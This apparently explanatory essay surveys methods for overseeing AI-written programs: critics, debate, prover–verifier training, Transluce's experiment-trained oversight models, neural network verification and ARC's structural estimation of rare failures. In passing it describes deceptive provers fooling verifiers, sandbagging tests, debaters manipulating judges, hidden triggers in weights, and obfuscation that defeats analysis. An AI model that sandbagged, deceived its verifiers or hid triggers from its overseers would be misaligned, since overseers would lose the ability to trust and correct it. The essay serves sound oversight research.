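A critic is a model trained to point out faults instead of giving a verdict. In 2024, OpenAI used human feedback to train a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. The method relies on people being able to confirm a fault more easily than they can find it. This is clearly true when the critic reports that a leap-year function fails for 1900, because anyone who knows the rule can check. It is less true of a comment about how two parts of a large codebase interact, as Trębacz's hour of work illustrates.

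A critic also has to find the faults. Trębacz and colleagues tested this with serious problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found many of them even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. This supports the idea that reviewing code can take less computation than writing it. But the test could not include faults that the earlier reviewer had missed, and as the new reviewer's computation decreased, its results worsened faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

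A critic is most useful to the overseer if it must supply a failing input, because she can then run the program on that input herself. This makes the task a contest for counterexamples, in which failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that the honest side can always show the person a weak point in the other side's argument, so that the person can settle the dispute by answering one small question.

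Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. They agree on the starting point, so the overseer asks each for the state halfway through. If the answers match, the disagreement begins in the second half, and otherwise in the first. After 20 rounds of halving, only one step is left, and she can check it by hand.

The calculation has a definite state after every step, and each step either follows the rules or doesn't. Many questions about programs lack this structure. Two systems might disagree about whether a plan for a reservoir would flood a town, and narrow the disagreement to how much water the riverbed will absorb. The overseer may still not know the answer to this narrower question.

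Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The paper accepts that breaking up a question helps as long as people judge the parts better than the whole, but leaves open how often they do. Debate poses a further danger in the cases that concern Barstad. It presents a person with arguments written by an AI, so a system that can manipulate people has an opportunity to do so.

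### Prover–verifier training

One version of the prover–verifier games mentioned earlier uses two kinds of prover. A helpful prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a deceptive prover earns one when the verifier accepts its incorrect solutions. The verifier learns from both provers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that are easy to check.

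Training a verifier against opponents requires known correct answers, so developers can do it only in the range they can evaluate. They then have to assume that if the training opponents can't fool the verifier, a later and possibly more capable author can't either. If the overseer can't check that author's programs, she won't see the errors the verifier accepts.

Known answers still make a large difference because they reveal when a deceptive prover has fooled the verifier, and each such case provides a new training example of a wrong solution. Without known answers, a successful deception looks the same as a right answer, which helps explain the results of *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

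### Training on the outputs of experiments

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, a plan from the AI research lab Transluce, proposes using the results of running code to train a model that answers questions about another model, called the subject. Unlike labels from people, who can be fooled, these results don't depend on what anyone believes.

In one of its examples, a short Python program tests whether a subject sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability) on a given kind of task. The program has a model write 20 tasks of that kind, runs the subject on each task with and without a "safety eval" label, and has another model rate the replies from 0 to 10. It then prints whether the label lowered the average rating by more than 1.5 points, followed by the kind of task.

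The oversight model learns to predict each printed value from everything before it. Because the kind of task comes after the result, the model learns to infer from a result, such as "the label lowered the rating", the tasks on which it happens. Transluce aims for about 100,000 such programs, based on experiments in published papers, with 10,000 inputs for each. Users of the finished model could check its answers by running the code.

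The plan assumes that any well-defined question about a model can be restated as a question about what some program prints. Transluce supports this assumption with worked examples but has not yet reported any training results. It proposes starting with small models and about 10,000 training sequences, and scaling up only if the early stages succeed.

Running the code accurately records what happened in the experiment, but in the sandbagging example the experiment includes a rating by a language model. If that model prefers long replies to correct ones, the oversight model will learn to predict that preference. Many of Transluce's examples contain a learned judge in this way, so the regress continues, because the judge inside the program also needs checking. An experiment that compares outputs with known right answers would avoid this problem, but it is possible only where someone has those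 answers.

Rare failures are hard to detect here too. Suppose a leap-year function has a trigger that makes it fail for the year 48,731. The training data would probably not include the function's result for that year, so the oversight model would have to infer the trigger from something else, such as triggers in other programs or, if the function is a neural network, its hidden states.

### Approval and correlated evidence

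Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems researching whether the next AI system is safe could produce convincing but wrong assessments, even if none of them intends to deceive. This research involves many judgements that people are bad at and cannot easily check. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. These may also look unlike human mistakes, which makes them harder to recognise.

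They also address how to combine evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program is bad. She consults ten judges, each of which approves every good program and a third of bad ones. If the judges err independently, a bad program gets all ten approvals with probability (1/3)^10, so ten approvals reduce the chance that the program is bad to about 0.002%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten judges rely on the same false assumption, in which case they approve everything. A bad program then gets ten approvals at least 10% of the time, and the chance that an approved program is bad is about

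0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

Adding more judges that make the same assumption would not lower this figure. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared assumptions to be common among AI systems, which often have the same weights, training data and training methods.

Their argument is weaker for ordinary software. They list writing code for an experiment among the tasks with clear criteria for success. Developers can also release a compiler and fix it when it fails, but after one overconfident assessment of a dangerous AI system, they might have no chance to correct the mistake. A program that controls a reservoir is more like the dangerous AI system, because its first serious failure could flood a town.

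Another reply is that training models on more and more tasks with checkable answers will also improve their judgement on tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. Models have become good at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. The researchers answer that developers could train models to write well directly because people judge writing fairly well, so this progress doesn't show what will happen on tasks that people judge badly.

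Trębacz and colleagues treat their reviewer as one of several safeguards, alongside tests and monitoring of what AI systems do. This is sensible if the safeguards have different weaknesses, but an overseer should measure whether they do. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them. The overseer could similarly plant faults in programs, as in a contest for counterexamples, and count how often all her judges miss the same one. That count would include misses caused by shared assumptions she had not thought of.

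## Estimating behaviour from a program's internal structure

A trained neural network is a long series of sums, products and simple functions. A person can't follow billions of these steps, but a computer can calculate what they do to a whole set of inputs at once, without running the network on any particular input. The probes described earlier also used a network's internal numbers, but were trained on labelled examples to interpret them.

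This kind of analysis can give a sound bound or an estimate. A sound bound guarantees, like a proof about source code, that the output stays within certain limits for every input in a stated set, including any hidden trigger in that set. An estimate, for instance that the output exceeds 3 for about one input in a million, may be more informative but can be wrong.

### Interval analysis

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x from 0 to 1 and computes

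h = max(0, 2x − 1) and y = 3h − x.

Interval analysis works out a range for each quantity from the ranges before it:

1. 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1.
2. h is therefore between 0 and 1.
3. 3h is between 0 and 3, and −x is between −1 and 0.
4. y is therefore between −1 and 3.

The true range is narrower, from −0.5 to 2. Until x reaches 0.5, h is 0 and y = −x, which falls from 0 to −0.5. After that, y = 3(2x − 1) − x = 5x − 3, which rises from −0.5 to 2. The interval bound is correct but loose because it ignores how h depends on x. For y to be 3, h would have to be 1 while x was 0, but h is 1 only when x is 1. If the overseer needs y to stay below 2.5, this network meets that requirement, but interval analysis can't confirm it.

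In a deeper network, each layer starts from the loose intervals of the layer before and can widen them further. Suppose a and b are each between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next takes half their sum and half their difference, which gives a and b again. Interval analysis puts a + b and a − b each between −2 and 2, so it also puts half their sum and half their difference between −2 and 2, which is twice as wide as the true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

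### Tighter bounds and larger networks

A verifier can keep some of the link between h and x by bounding h with formulas instead of fixed numbers. For every x from 0 to 1, h is at most x and at least (2x − 1)/6. Therefore

y ≤ 3x − x = 2x ≤ 2, and y ≥ (2x − 1)/2 − x = −0.5,

which is exactly the true range. Any multiple of 2x − 1 from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound for h, but a multiple of 0 would give only y ≥ −1. Verifiers search automatically for the multiples that give the tightest result.

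With larger networks, some slack usually remains even then, so verifiers split the problem into cases. In the tiny network, 2x − 1 would be below zero in one case and above zero in the other. Within each case, h has a simple formula with no "max". But every extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 neurons could require about a billion.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools that use these and related methods. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, although most sets of tasks used networks with fewer than 10 million. People proposed these networks as tests, and their sizes don't show what the tools could verify, because a tool could run out of time before settling a task. Some of the largest networks also had very few inputs, including one with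 up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. Llama 3.1-70B is about 500 times as large as the largest network in the competition.

A typical task is to check whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the pixels of one image change slightly. A proof that it does covers every such change to that image, but not other images. The overseer still needs a specification for the other images.

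The verifier also has to be trusted. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, is largely the work of Claude Code, an AI system that its developers used over two months. The organisers usually don't know the right verdict in advance. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that shows it, which the organisers can run. This check would miss the mistake if every tool wrongly reported that a property held. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers.

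SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, can report that a property holds after estimating the range of outputs from inputs it has tried. These verdicts are not proofs, and the tool's developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound.

### The Alignment Research Center's rule

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which described the problem of the two reporters, wants to estimate how often much larger networks fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out ARC's rule that an analyst should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a program's parts, so even if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the analyst can't assume they do so on others.

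The post gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if its count of prime factors is even and −1 if the count is odd. If S is the average score, the share is (1 + S)/2.

Suppose she checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Their scores add up to 40.

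- Sampling divides this sum by the number of samples. S is then 40/1,000 = 0.04, and the share is 52%.
- The structural estimate starts from a reason to expect as many even cases as odd ones, and treats the scores as unrelated to each other. The 1,000 checks then reveal nothing about the other numbers, whose expected score remains zero. S is 40/2^30, and the share is about 50.000002%.

The structural estimate is better here if its two assumptions are right. Mathematicians have proved that the average score is close to zero for large ranges, but they have not proved that the scores are unrelated in the way the estimate requires.

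Such an estimate can be terrible without a good reason for its starting point. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a program that returns 1 on all 100 tested inputs, out of 2^n possible inputs. If a rough analysis of the program's structure suggests an average output of 0, the estimate should be 100/2^n, while sampling gives 1. If the program always returns 1, sampling is right, and the estimator can give the same answer only after receiving an explanation of why.

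A good explanation of a program's internal structure makes it possible to estimate the probability of failures far too rare for sampling. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so the disaster's probability is 10^−18. Sampling the disaster itself would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the probability of each event separately would take only about 3 million in total. This estimate depends on the events being independent. If a single hidden trigger could cause all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

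### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is the Center's conjecture that structural estimates can always do at least as well as sampling on average. It concerns a program whose output M(c, x) depends on a question c and a random input x. The estimator receives the program, the question and an explanation of the program's structure, which can be about as long as the program itself. It may use as much computing time as N runs of the program. Its estimates G(c) must then satisfy

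average over c of [G(c) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling N random inputs for each question. The principle requires good estimates over many random questions because, if there were only one, the explanation could contain the answer.

The argument for the principle is that any result too unusual to be chance must have a cause in the program's structure. Alignment Research Center researchers give the example of a program that takes 100 input bits but uses only the first ten. Purely by chance, it returns 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. Given the explanation that only ten bits matter, an estimator can get the exact answer from 1,024 runs, while sampling 10,000 random inputs typically leaves an error of half a percentage point. With only 512 runs, however, the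 estimator does just slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires only that it match sampling.

The Center expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit, but it has not proved this or the principle itself. The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from structure, but the Center has no formal definition of that word.

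### Cumulant propagation

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much quantities vary and how far they vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from one.

Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer from the layer before. The calculation is exact when a layer adds up weighted inputs, but when a layer applies a function such as max(0, z), the method approximates the function with a series and leaves out the smaller terms. The mean at the last layer is the estimate of the network's average output.

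Take two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂). Each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.
2. The next layer subtracts them to get w = h₁ − h₂, which has mean 0 and variance 0.682.
3. The output is y = max(0, w). If w followed a bell curve, the mean of y would be 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.33.

The true mean is about 0.28. The estimate is too high because w does not follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Higher-order cumulants can correct for this, but they take more calculation. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its distribution is usually much closer to a bell curve.

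### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested cumulant propagation on networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs. With 256 neurons in each layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, these versions began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

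These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed number of layers and a sufficiently wide network, their method needs less arithmetic than sampling to reach the same average squared error, by a factor roughly equal to the network's width. The proof applies when the required error is small enough and the network uses polynomials in place of functions such as max(0, z). The experiments used the usual functions.

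For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last such function with a test of whether a value exceeded 3. They compared their method with 5,695 random samples, which took a similar amount of arithmetic. Sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Their method's typical relative error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower. The 3/n bound after 5,695 clean tests would be about 1 in 1,900. However, that bound holds for any network, while these estimates were accurate only on average over random ones.

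### Rare outputs of language models

Trained language models are harder to analyse. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular rare token as the next one when given random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

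They compared two main approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and draws them more often than normal. It then corrects for this. An input that is 1,000 times as likely as before counts as only 1/1,000 of a hit.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's internal state just before the output into two parts. It combines the first part from every run with the second part from every run, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial states. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

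Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. The second approach assumes the two parts are independent. It also learns what the parts look like from samples, so it only partly follows the Center's rule. It uses the model's internal state, whereas the extreme-value forecasts discussed earlier extend a trend in the model's measured outputs.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because some searches are infeasible. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero for that code's probability. But treating the codes as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256.

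The ranking of the two approaches is less clear than it first looked. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer would not know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition overestimated the probabilities.

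Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token and creates new states near them. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the states, the estimate is one in a million. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more between tokens, and some were far too low. The best-scoring method depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. An overseer deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous program might reasonably prefer estimates that tend to be too high, even if that means rejecting some safe programs.

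### From random networks to trained ones

The results of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues are averages over random weights. A method with a small average error can still be badly wrong about one network in a million, and the overseer's network is not random. Training can create patterns that rarely arise by chance, and someone who plants a hidden trigger chooses the weights deliberately. In trained networks, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and a method that tracks only low-order ones will miss them.

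Alignment Research Center researchers compare their plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the first case, because every network starts training with random weights. The next step, which they expect to be much harder, is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. The estimator would receive an explanation (also called "advice") that points out the important structure. This explanation might be no easier for people to understand than the network itself.

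The Center has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained. The explanation can include the numbers the estimator needs, but the problem of adding up their effects efficiently is unsolved. The Center also says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure as advice.

The explanation has to come from a trustworthy source. The Center does not require that the estimator can check the explanation, because a separate algorithm is supposed to write it while observing the training. If the untrusted AI system wrote the explanation instead, it could describe two events as independent when a hidden trigger causes both.

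### Real inputs and real failures

Bell-curve inputs and random tokens have exact mathematical descriptions, but the questions people ask a language model do not. The Center accepts that people have to use samples to learn about inputs that lack such a description. It considers this safer than judging the model by samples of its outputs, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, whereas nothing has shaped the inputs for that purpose unless someone has tampered with the data. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, the analyst can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output from its weights. The Center has spent little time on more realistic cases.

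An estimate also applies only to the distribution of inputs it assumes, as the 3/n bound does. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible input a nonzero probability. The estimator must then detect extremely rare failures. If a 64-bit adder is wrong for one pair of numbers and all pairs are equally likely, the estimator has to distinguish a failure rate of about 3 × 10^−39 from zero.

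The overseer must also define failure in a way a computer can calculate. For an adder or a leap-year function, a failure could be any output that differs from a reference program's. Wu and Hilton suggest that a fixed language model could decide whether some code contains a bug, but that model's mistakes would then affect the estimate. Nobody has a formal definition of a wrong answer for Barstad's human-answer predictor, so the overseer cannot estimate a failure rate from its weights.

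### Obfuscation and the Center's reply

Someone can also rewrite a program to make its structure unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. The Alignment Research Center describes it as a way to rewrite any program so that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If an untrusted author hid a trigger in a network's weights this way, studying the weights would be no more useful than running the network, and even the largest feasible number of runs might not find the trigger.

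In response, the Center proposes an algorithm that would run during training and add each new piece of structure to the explanation as it formed, before later changes could hide it. The Center hopes the estimator could then draw on everything the model had learned, including any fact the model needed for a harmful plan. It thinks the algorithm might take as much computing time as the training itself.

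Nobody has shown that this works. The Center believes that an algorithm with the same resources as the training process can always find a good enough explanation, but has not proved it. Even for networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues don't know whether structural estimates can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the network is narrow and the estimate must be very precise.

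An overseer who receives only the finished program also cannot watch its training. She would have to train the program herself, with the recording algorithm running from the start, or get a complete training record that the author could not have falsified.
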